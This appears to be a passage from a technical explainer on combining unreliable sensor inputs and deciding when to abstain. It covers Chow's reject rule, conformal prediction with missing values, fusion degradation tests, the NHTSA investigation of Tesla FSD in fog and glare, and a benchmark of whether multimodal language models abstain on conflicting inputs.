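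Evidential methods also don't always beat simpler designs on clean data. In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026), a recent method that merges the features of all the views before classifying was more accurate than the method of Han and colleagues on five of six data sets, with 99.7% against 87.6% on images of leaves.

A more accurate method can still state the wrong confidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on eight data sets. The method of Han and colleagues averaged a gap of 40 percentage points. On the face images, its gap was 74.5 points even though 91% of its answers were correct, so its confidence must have been far too low. The router reduced the average gap to 18 points, which is still poor calibration.

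## Deciding when to abstain

Every method of combining sources produces an answer, even when all the sources are bad. A system that can abstain needs a separate rule to decide whether the answer is worth giving. The standard rule comes from early research on character recognition.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of minimizing expected loss, with separate losses for errors, rejections and correct answers. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for abstaining.

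If the system answers with class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x), so this is also its expected cost. The cost is lowest for the class with the largest posterior. The system should therefore give that class as its answer if 1 − max P(k | x) is no more than c, or in other words if

max P(k | x) ≥ 1 − c

and otherwise abstain. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and a referral to a specialist costs 5, c is 0.05 and the system needs a posterior of at least 95%. With two classes, the larger posterior is never below 0.5, so abstaining makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error. The cost can also vary with the input, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Handing control to a driver, for example, costs more in the middle of a turn than on an empty road.

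The system only has to determine which side of the threshold the posterior is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, it doesn't matter whether the posterior is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Small errors in the posterior therefore matter only if they move it across the threshold.

In the three-channel speech example, noise in channel 2 makes a typical A look more like a B. With c = 0.1, the recognizer answers if its posterior is at least 0.9:

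| Channels dropped | Favored class | Posterior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 0.953 | Answers, wrongly |
| 2 (correct mask) | A | 0.989 | Answers, correctly |
| 1 and 2 | Neither | 0.5 | Abstains |
| 1 (wrong mask) | B | 0.9994 | Answers, wrongly |

No choice of c can fix the error that the wrong mask causes. The system would reject the resulting wrong answer only if c were below 0.0006, and it would then reject the correct answer too.

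The recognizer could correct its posteriors for a known rate of mask errors. Suppose a fifth of the masks are wrong, and a wrong mask makes the answer no better than a coin toss. The posterior of 0.9994 then becomes 0.8 × 0.9994 + 0.2 × 0.5, or just under 0.9, and the system abstains. But the same correction reduces the correct answer's posterior from 0.989 to 0.891, so the system abstains on that too. To do better, it would need information about which masks are likely to be wrong.

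*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can help if a system is regularly overconfident about one class, but not if the error depends on where the noise falls.

### Total evidence

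A system can't decide whether to abstain from its reliability weights, because they stay the same when all the sources get worse by the same factor. If the camera and radar both become ten times noisier, their weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the standard deviation of the combined estimate rises from 0.89 m to 8.9 m.

Chow's rule also applies to distance estimates once the designer defines an error, for example as being off by more than 2 m. The probability of an error is then 2.5% in clear weather and 82% with the noisier sensors. With c = 0.1, the system answers in the first case and abstains in the second. The decision depends on the total precision, which has fallen from 1.25 to 0.0125, not on each sensor's share of it.

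This works only if the reported deviations increase as the sensors degrade. If they stay at their original values, the system will calculate 0.89 m and answer, unless a large difference between the two readings reveals the problem.

In classification, evidential methods such as that of Han and colleagues base uncertainty on the total evidence. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) calls this uncertainty vacuity and tests how it changes when a modality is missing. With pictures of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones, average vacuity was 0.19 with both, 0.24 with the picture alone and 0.37 with the sound alone. When the task was to detect whether a speaker was being funny, it was 0.09 with only the words and 0.19 with the voice and face but no words. Vacuity therefore reflects how informative the available modalities are as well as how many there are.

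However, vacuity doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate. With every modality present, average vacuity on the humor test was only 0.07, but the system was right just 61% of the time on a question with two possible answers. On the digits, vacuity was higher, at 0.19, but so was accuracy, at 71%. A system can have a lot of evidence that is almost evenly divided between the classes, so it has to check the posterior as well. Strong sources that contradict each other are also a reason to abstain, and *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), a test for language models, counts abstention as the correct response in such cases.

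### Posteriors that are too sharp

Speech recognizers based on hidden Markov models tend to produce posteriors too close to 0 or 1 because they multiply the likelihoods of successive slices of sound as if the slices were independent given the state. But the slices are only a hundredth of a second apart, and a vowel changes little in that time, so the recognizer counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

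Suppose ten slices of a noisy vowel each favor the wrong word by 2 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 and a posterior of 0.999, so the system answers instead of abstaining. If the slices were exact copies, the correct odds would still be 2 to 1.

If the slices of a steady sound follow bell curves with equal variances and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the recognizer should add up the log odds of the n slices and divide the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ten slices and ρ = 0.9, it divides by 9.1. The odds fall to about 2.1 to 1 and the posterior to 0.68, so the system abstains. Without this correction, a longer noise makes the recognizer more confident because it fills more slices.

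Dividing the log odds by 9.1 is the same as raising each likelihood to the power of 1/9.1, much like applying a stream exponent. If two words have equal priors, this doesn't change which one is more probable. Testing only accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the posteriors were too sharp.

Images have the same problem, since neighboring points tend to be alike. Chow (1962) dropped the usual assumption of independence and found that dependence between neighbors significantly affected recognition of hand-printed characters, though he tested only 50 sets.

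### Risk and coverage

A designer who doesn't trust the posteriors can measure how often the system is wrong at each level of confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier with a score for each input and a threshold the score must reach for the system to answer. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

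Suppose a designer runs a digit recognizer on 1,000 held-out recordings, which played no part in its training and whose correct answers are known. The last column adds 1 for each error and 0.1 for each abstention:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 51 | 85% | 6% | 66 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | 52 |
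| 0.99 | 300 | 2 | 30% | 0.7% | 72 |

The cost is lowest at 0.9, the threshold that Chow's rule gives for c = 0.1. If the posteriors were too close to 0 or 1, the lowest cost would be at a higher threshold, and the designer could find that threshold from the table without correcting the posteriors.

The designer can estimate the errors without labels, but only if the posteriors are correct. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the system reject 20 more recordings. Each had a 9% to 10% chance of being misclassified, so the change avoids about two errors. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) uses this idea to show that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rate at each threshold.

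A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every error. The recognizer in the table gets 900 recordings right, so with perfect ranking it could answer 90% of them without a mistake. Instead, its selective risk is 6% at 85% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference the selective classification gap and show that better calibration does little to close it. Changing every reported confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 may make the confidence more accurate, but the risk-coverage curve stays the same if the order of the inputs doesn't change.

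In tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, dividing a classifier's raw scores by a constant (temperature scaling) improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order in which inputs ranked by confidence.

The threshold also depends on which recordings happened to be in the held-out set. If the designer wants a selective risk of at most 2%, a threshold of 0.9 meets this target on the held-out set, with 12 errors in 600 answers, but a system with a true error rate of 3.5% could plausibly make so few errors by luck. Even the 2 errors in 300 answers at a threshold of 0.99 are compatible with a true rate of 2.4%. The designer needs more recordings to be confident that the risk is at most 2% at either threshold.

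Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the result is due to luck. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for this search. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and the paper does not claim robustness if they don't.

### When the inputs get worse

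Corruption breaks that assumption. Rabanser and Papernot tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, on images with increasingly severe artificial damage. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The selective classification gap widened in both tests, and it kept widening as the artificial damage became more severe. The classifiers increasingly gave wrong answers with high confidence, so abstaining on the least confident answers no longer removed most of the errors.

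A better score can help a classifier decide when to abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how typical an input is of those the classifier gets right with how typical it is of those it gets wrong. In tests with two large image models, CLIP and EVA, these scores consistently gave the best risk-coverage tradeoff of the methods compared and remained stable at low coverage. The tests included unusual images, such as sketches and artistic renderings. The comparison shows which score ranks inputs best, but a threshold chosen on ordinary images could still give a different error rate on damaged ones.

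*Certify or Refuse* (2026) examines when a guarantee on selective risk still holds after the inputs change. It assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, and that no kind of input is more than B times as common in use as in the labeled data. If 1% of the labeled images show fog and half of the images in use do, B has to be about 50. With 1,000 labeled images, the designer would have only ten foggy ones from which to judge half of the system's work. If none of the labeled images show fog, no value of B is large enough, and the method can't certify the system. The method also assigns infinite risk to a system that rejects every input, so such a system can't be certified.

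### Prediction sets

A model can abstain partially by returning several candidate answers instead of one. If noise covers both consonants of "five", a speech recognizer can reply "five or nine" and let a person or another system decide. Conformal prediction produces sets of candidates like this, with a guarantee on how often they contain the correct answer.

1. The designer sets aside n labeled examples for calibration and chooses a permitted error rate α.
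2. For each example, the system computes a score that is high when the correct answer fits badly. A common choice is 1 minus the posterior of the correct class.
3. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, the system returns every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every digit with a posterior of at least 0.15. When "five" and "nine" each have a posterior near one half, it returns both.

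The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally probable. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% here. Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of inputs answered.

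The guarantee doesn't require good posteriors. If they are too sharp, the threshold moves to compensate. But the guarantee applies only to the average over all sets. Suppose half of the sets contain a single class and miss the true class 20% of the time, while the other half contain several classes and never miss it. The overall hit rate is the guaranteed 90%, but a system that answered only when the set had one member would have a selective risk of 20%.

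A corrupted input is likely to score higher than the calibration inputs. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set the threshold on clean images and tested it on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage to photographs. The hit rate was 84% with a moderate change in brightness but 5% with the most severe change in contrast, where 76% of the sets were empty because no class reached the required posterior.

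An empty set is a clear signal to abstain, so this system detected most of the damage. But the remaining 24% of the sets, which contained about 1.3 classes on average, were unreliable. Only 5% of all sets included the correct class, so about 78% of these non-empty sets missed it. With the most severe blur, half of the sets were empty and more than half of the others missed the correct class.

The choice of score determines how the failure appears. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested models that match images to text descriptions on images damaged by noise, blur and compression. One type of set adds classes in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. As the damage increased from the mildest to the most severe level, the average share of these sets that contained the correct class fell from 91%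 to 87% for CLIP and from 89% to 70% for SigLIP. In the heaviest noise, the sets grew to between 146 and 271 classes on average. Sets built with a threshold on each class's own posterior contained the correct class only 15% to 32% of the time under strong corruption. A set of 200 classes is useless as an answer, but the user can tell from its size that something is wrong.

### Missing values

Missing values can cause a less visible failure, in which the average hit rate is correct but the rate for some groups of inputs is much lower. If 90% of patients have complete records and a hit rate of 94%, and the other 10% lack an important test and have a hit rate of 54%, the average is 90%.

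Zaffran and colleagues studied this for numeric predictions, where the set is an interval. They proved that filling in missing values before conformal prediction preserves the average hit rate, whatever the reason they are missing, as long as the filling method treats all examples alike. The hit rate for a particular mask can still be far too low, because the outcome is harder to predict when an important value is missing.

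They give a formula for the ideal length of the interval when the outcome is a weighted sum of bell-curve features plus noise:

length = 2z √(variance due to the missing features + variance of the noise)

For a 90% interval, z is 1.645. The first variance is the uncertainty left about the missing features' contribution after the system accounts for the observed features. In one of their simulations, with three correlated features, the formula gives an interval length of 3.3 with nothing missing, 4.8 without the most important feature, and 6.1 without the two most important. A system that always used 3.3 would have a hit rate of about 62% in the last case.

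Calibrating each mask separately is difficult because even ten features can be missing in 1,023 ways, and most of these will rarely or never occur in the calibration data. Zaffran and colleagues instead give the calibration examples the same gaps as the new input. If the new patient lacks a blood test, the system deletes that test from the calibration patients' records, fills in the gaps, and computes the threshold from how wrong its predictions are without the test.

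The exact version of this method can use only calibration patients who have every measurement the new patient has. It excludes a patient without a blood pressure reading if the new patient has one. The nested version keeps that patient but hides the new patient's blood pressure when comparing the two. This uses all the data but tends to make the intervals too wide.

In tests on ordinary data sets with 20% of the numerical values deleted at random, both versions reached about 90% coverage or more even for the worst mask, while the standard method fell far below 90% on three of the four data sets plotted. When predicting blood platelet levels from the records of 28,855 trauma patients, all the conformal methods had average coverage above 90%. The standard method fell below 90% for patients with complete records, and the new methods corrected this.

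Their proof for individual masks requires that values be missing completely at random, as when a device fails for reasons unrelated to the patient. But doctors often skip a test because the patient seems healthy, and noise in a recording covers the quiet cells first, so the gaps depend on the values they hide. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) relies on the same assumption in its proof, though its methods also worked in simulations that dropped it. Simulations may miss the harmful cases, however. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) searched for damaging patterns of missing values in the training data. With less than 30% of one column missing, the nested method's hit rate fell more than 8 percentage points below its 80% target.

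Two later methods are designed to remove the assumption. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) fills in the missing values in the calibration data, then applies the new input's mask, which marks the values that input is missing. It gives more weight to the examples that most resemble real inputs with that mask. This works whatever the cause of the missing values, if the weights are right, but the system has to estimate them.

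Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, don't fill in missing values. They let the threshold depend on the mask and on the outputs of decision trees, which can handle gaps directly. One version guarantees the hit rate for all inputs that lack a given feature, and another guarantees it for each mask that occurs in the calibration data. For masks in general, the guarantee is only approximate. In a test on predicting length of stay in intensive care, with 300 features and 50 masks, most masks had a valid hit rate. The target was 90%, and the masks that fell below 85% hardly ever appeared in the calibration data.

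When whole modalities are missing, there are few enough masks to calibrate each one separately. Moayedikia did this with the pictures and recordings of digits. A single threshold for all inputs gave a hit rate of 89% when both modalities were present but 67% when one was missing. With a separate threshold for each mask, the hit rate was 89% in both cases, but the average set grew from 1.8 digits to 5.7, so the system often came close to abstaining. Each mask needs about a hundred labeled examples, which is manageable for the three masks of two modalities but would mean over 100,000 examples for ten modalities.

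All these methods also assume that the system has the correct mask. This is reasonable for a missing blood test or an unplugged microphone, but in noisy speech the mask is only an estimate. If the recognizer in the three-channel example wrongly drops channel 1, it will use the threshold for recordings in which channel 1 really was bad and channel 2 was good. In those recordings, a posterior of 0.9994 for B is almost always right, so the prediction set will contain only B.

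## How sensor-fed systems degrade when inputs fail

Weights and thresholds that work on clean inputs may stop working when a sensor fails. Engineers can test for this by corrupting one input in steps and measuring the whole system's performance at each step. Plotting performance against the severity of the corruption gives a degradation curve.

A degradation curve needs a baseline, since almost any system does worse when its inputs get worse. The natural baseline is the best system that uses only the intact inputs. If the camera is failing and the radar is fine, the baseline is the best radar-only system. If the system that combines camera and radar does worse than that, the result is called catastrophic fusion.

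### Covering the speaker's lips

Movellan and Mineiro (1998), in *Robust Sensor Fusion*, tested how a speech recognizer that combined sound with video of the speaker's lips handled damaged sound and video. Twelve students said the digits "one" to "four" twice each, for 96 recordings. Movellan and Mineiro trained the recognizer on clean recordings of eleven speakers, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for every speaker. They damaged the video by covering part of it with a gray patch, and the sound by adding noise from inside a car on a busy highway.

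With clean sound and no video, the recognizer got 95.8% of the digits right. The table shows how it performed with the same clean sound and increasingly damaged video. Standard fusion assumes a fixed amount of noise in each source, while adjusted fusion re-estimates the noise for each recording.

| Picture covered | Standard fusion (% correct) | Adjusted fusion (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0 | 97.9 |
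| 10% | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 96.9 |
| 40% | 81.3 | 93.8 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 93.8 |
| 80% | 70.8 | 95.8 |
| 100% | 61.5 | 93.8 |

Clean video helped slightly, but covering a fifth of the picture pushed standard fusion well below the 95.8% accuracy of sound alone. With the picture fully covered, standard fusion made 37 errors, compared with 4 for sound alone. Adjusted fusion stayed within two recordings of sound alone throughout, a difference too small to mean much in a set of 96.

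Adjusted fusion can still do worse than a single source, although Movellan and Mineiro conclude that it doesn't suffer from catastrophic fusion. When they covered 20% of the picture and made the noise so loud that no speech remained, the adjusted recognizer got 62.5% right from the lips alone but only 41.7% from lips and sound together. The noise included a talk-radio station, so it may still have resembled speech. A test that damaged only one source would not have revealed this failure.

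Combining sound and lip images helped most when both were somewhat damaged. With a tenth of the picture covered and noise about four times as powerful as the speech, the adjusted recognizer scored 67.7% using sound alone, 74.0% using the lips alone and 80.2% using both.

### Why a bad source can gain influence

Standard fusion fails here because a measurement that fits no word can still strongly favor one word over another. Suppose a video measurement should be 0 for word A and 1 for word B, with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2 favors B by about 4.5 to 1. If the patch pushes the value to 10, the measurement is far from both words, but the squared distances are 100 and 81, so the odds for B rise to about 13,000 to 1. The video therefore has more influence on the result as the damage gets worse.

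Movellan and Mineiro's adjustment lets each word choose the noise level that best explains the measurements. For a source with N measurements, this reduces the odds for B to

(distance from A / distance from B)ᴺ

With one measurement, a value of 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, and a value of 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, or about 1.1 to 1. As the damage grows, the odds approach 1 to 1 and the source loses its influence, without anyone flagging the picture as bad.

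The adjusted rule needs enough measurements to estimate the noise. In simulations with 100 measurements per source, it never did worse than the best possible sound-only system. With two measurements per source, Movellan and Mineiro claim only that it was clearly more robust than the standard rule.

The adjusted rule also does not protect against conflicting input. A clear picture of the wrong word lies close to that word's expected values, so the rule estimates little noise. In the one-measurement example, a value of 1.01 favors B by 101 to 1 under the adjusted rule and by less than 2 to 1 under the standard one.

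### Choosing a fair baseline

*On Robustness to Missing Video For Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2022) proposes a similar criterion, that an audio-visual recognizer missing video frames should perform no worse than one that uses only sound. It also notes that researchers have little consensus on how to evaluate robustness. They can differ, for example, in their choice of baseline.

When the camera is damaged, a system that combines camera and radar should be compared with a network trained on radar alone, because a designer could have built that instead. Blanking out the camera in the combined network and using the result as the radar-only score is a shortcut that can make the baseline too low. Suppose this method gives 60%, while a network trained on radar alone reaches 75%. A combined system that scores 65% with a damaged camera would beat the 60% baseline but still do worse than the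 network trained on radar alone.

Averages can also hide a failure. If a combined system scores 95% in clear weather and 55% in fog, its average over equal amounts of each is 75%. A radar-only system that scores 70% in both has a lower average but scores 15 points higher in fog. The results therefore have to show the combined system's score at each severity, with the single-sensor score beside it.

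### Cameras, lidar and radar

The physics of a vehicle's sensors determines which ones fail together. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Fog droplets are usually larger than the wavelengths of light that cameras and lidar use, so they scatter that light. Cameras and lidar thus tend to get worse together in fog, and a system that treats their errors as independent will be overconfident. Automotive radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog with little loss, but it captures much less detail. Low sun can blind a camera while leaving the radar unaffected.

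Snow hides real objects and also adds false evidence, because flakes near a car reflect its laser pulses and can look like small objects.

Misalignment is harder to notice than a dead sensor. If a bump turns a camera by one degree, the image stays sharp, but an object 50 m away appears almost 0.9 m to one side of its true position. A system that weights the camera by estimated image noise would still give it full weight. The system can find the fault only by comparing the camera's output with other information, such as lidar data or the car's own motion.

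Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested 24 systems that locate objects around a car. They simulated 27 kinds of input corruption, including bad weather, sensor faults and misalignment. Systems that combined lidar and cameras were generally more robust, and camera-only systems were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Motion-related faults, such as errors in correcting for the car's own movement, hurt every system badly.

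Fusion can outperform camera-only systems without degrading gracefully. When only the camera is damaged, the combined system has to perform at least as well as lidar alone, and when fog damages both sensors, the relevant comparison may be radar. The realism of simulated fog also depends on the model that generates it.

### Training for missing inputs

The least demanding way to prepare a network for missing inputs is to remove inputs at random during training. The network sometimes receives camera and radar together and sometimes only one of them, so it can't depend entirely on either. *Tackling missing modalities in audio visual representation learning using masked autoencoders* states that audio-visual networks without such robustness can fail catastrophically when audio or video is missing, for example because of low bandwidth. Its method uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns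 by reconstructing hidden parts of its input, and beat strong baselines in 10 of 12 cases.

Training a network with some inputs removed prepares it for missing data, but not necessarily for corrupted data. A network that has learned to ignore blank frames may still rely on foggy ones, because the two look very different. The training data needs to include both missing and corrupted inputs.

Explicit reliability weights seem to help most when a system hasn't been trained on the kind of damage it encounters, and less when it has. Both versions of Movellan and Mineiro's recognizer were trained only on clean recordings, so the improvement from 61.5% to 93.8% came entirely from estimating the noise. Hong and colleagues' much later audio-visual recognizer was trained on damaged sound and video, and explicit reliability scores reduced its error rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Neither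 experiment involved a vehicle, so this is only a reasonable guess for cameras and radar.

A designer can also build separate branches, each able to run alone, and switch off the branch whose sensor fails. A bad camera then can't distort the radar branch's calculation. However, each branch needs its own training and testing, and the system still needs a way to detect the fault and switch off the branch. Branches that share a power supply or a clock can also fail at the same time.

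### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Besides answering or abstaining, a vehicle can keep driving in a reduced mode that needs less from its sensors. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15 m before braking and 75 m while braking, so it has to detect an obstacle at least 90 m away. If fog cuts the detection range to 50 m, the car can still stop in time at about 78 km/h. To slow down by the right amount, it has to estimate that its range has fallen to 50 m, which is an estimate of absolute reliability.

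Handing over to a person takes longer. If a driver needs 3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, the car covers 90 m in that time and another 75 m while braking. The alert must come when the obstacle is at least 165 m away, which is 5.5 seconds ahead at the original speed. In thick fog, both the car's sensors and the driver may be unable to see that far, so the fog itself has to trigger the alert.

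The remaining option is to stop, which is sometimes the most dangerous one. A car that stops in a highway lane in fog becomes an obstacle to drivers who can't see it. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors switch off, and a drone has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land.

To extend Chow's rule for abstaining to these choices, the car picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that the car misses an obstacle ahead. Suppose the expected loss is 100p for driving on, 20p + 1 for slowing down, and 10 for stopping in the lane. The car should drive on while p is below 1.25%, slow down between 1.25% and 45%, and stop above 45%. If the car can pull onto a shoulder, and stopping there has an expected loss of only 3, it should stop once p passes 10%. The best action for the same camera image can therefore depend on the stretch of road.

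A car also makes this decision many times a second, and the decision shouldn't keep flipping. Suppose the car checks ten frames a second and each clear frame has a 1% chance of looking degraded. An alarm triggered by a single degraded frame will go off falsely about six times a minute, and the car will keep braking and speeding up, or handing control back and forth. If the alarm needs three degraded frames in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 28 hours, but the car detects a real failure 0.2 seconds later, after travelling another 6 m at highway speed.

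That calculation assumes independent frames. A shadow or a splash of water lasts for many frames, so false alarms would be more common in practice. Designers can reduce flicker further by using two thresholds. For example, the car might enter the reduced mode when its confidence in the camera falls below 0.4 and leave only after confidence has stayed above 0.7 for several seconds. Entering quickly and leaving slowly makes sense when a missed fault is worse than a few minutes of slow driving.

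### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a continuing investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. The driver has to supervise FSD at all times. NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether Tesla's updates had changed its ability to do so.

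Tesla's FSD system relies on cameras alone to detect the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving away from combined cameras and radar in mid-2021, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. Because the system has no other type of sensor to fall back on, its safety in fog or glare depends heavily on that software and on the driver.

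NHTSA closed this preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Such a late alert is of little use if a driver needs several seconds to take over. NHTSA also found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

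Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal November 2023 crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA noted in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

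These findings don't show how often the detection software fails, because NHTSA started from crashes and so left out cases in which an alert came in time. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. To estimate the failure rate, it would need to know how far cars drove with FSD in poor visibility and how often the software gave a correct warning.

NHTSA (2026) says in the document opening its engineering analysis that it will assess whether the software can detect degraded conditions and alert the driver with enough time to respond. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary stage. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA has not yet concluded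 that there is a defect.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long the software takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long before FSD disengages. It also asked how many detections were correct, missed or false, and about any tradeoffs Tesla observed when trying to reduce false braking. With a stricter alarm threshold, the car would slow down needlessly less often, but the software would miss fog more often.

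NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. In another request, it asks Tesla to explain public claims such as Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight.

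NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests a comparison of cameras with and without radar, the baseline test most needed here, but the letter doesn't include the document's findings.

Little of Tesla's response is public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire answer. In a letter about another submission, Tesla argued that the material revealed how FSD works in reduced visibility and the company's internal analysis of the system's effectiveness. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the investigation's web page had 55 documents, nearly all either fully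 redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

Tesla then asked for more time to answer eight of the July requests, including those about the crashes, the radar document, the alerts and the false alarms. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight from 12 August to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after the new deadline, still describes the case as an engineering analysis.

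## Whether multimodal language models abstain on corrupted inputs

Tesla's software has a separate component for detecting when the cameras can't see, but a multimodal language model usually doesn't. Such a model takes in pictures, sound and text and answers in words. It turns each patch of an image, slice of sound and piece of text into a list of numbers called a token, then combines the tokens through attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are, rescales the scores to sum to 1, and uses them as weights in an average. It does this many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers.

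Attention could in principle give less weight to unreliable inputs, but the usual training doesn't require it. Developers train these models mainly to predict text, so a blurred image loses influence only if ignoring blurred images improved those predictions during training. The attention weights are also only relative, like those of the camera and radar. No single number inside the model shows how much weight it gives to sound, so researchers have to infer this by changing one input and observing how the answer changes.

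### Replacing video, sound and text

OMD-Bench, published in March 2026, applies this method to three modalities at once. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Dipta and Parvez chose 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, thunder and a ticking clock, that people can recognize from a video, a sound or a written passage alone. People recognized them 93% to 95% of the time in each modality, so no modality was much easier than the others.

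Each question also requires knowing a fact, such as which country developed the car. There are five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and an option to abstain. The researchers then replaced the video, the sound, the text or any combination of them with clear material about other objects. This gives eight patterns, including one with nothing replaced. The benchmark has 4,080 cases, because each of the 255 questions appears in all eight patterns and in two versions, one with real material and one with AI-generated video and sound.

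The table shows how often people and five of the ten models abstained on the synthetic version, when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Abstained (%) | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 2.0 | 6.1 | 22.6 | 61.0 |
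| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Every model abstained more often as the number of replacements grew, so all of them responded to the conflict to some extent. But the gap between the last two columns was much smaller for every model than for people. In one case with everything replaced, MiniCPM received a passage about the horse Black Beauty and a question about cats. It answered instead of abstaining, and its reasoning was that being born on a farm fits the life of a cat.

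Gemini 2.5's mean confidence fell only from 99.7% with nothing replaced to 96.9% with everything replaced. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to the option it chose. That option could be to abstain, so high confidence can be justified even when everything is replaced. But only 60% of the model's choices were correct in that condition, so its mean confidence was about 37 percentage points too high.

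### Whether one input in three is enough

The comparison with people depends on what counts as a correct answer. When two modalities have been replaced, the video might show a car while the text describes bells and the sound is rain. Nothing in the inputs marks the car as the real subject, and only one of the three supports it. Yet under the human labels, the correct response is almost always to answer rather than abstain.

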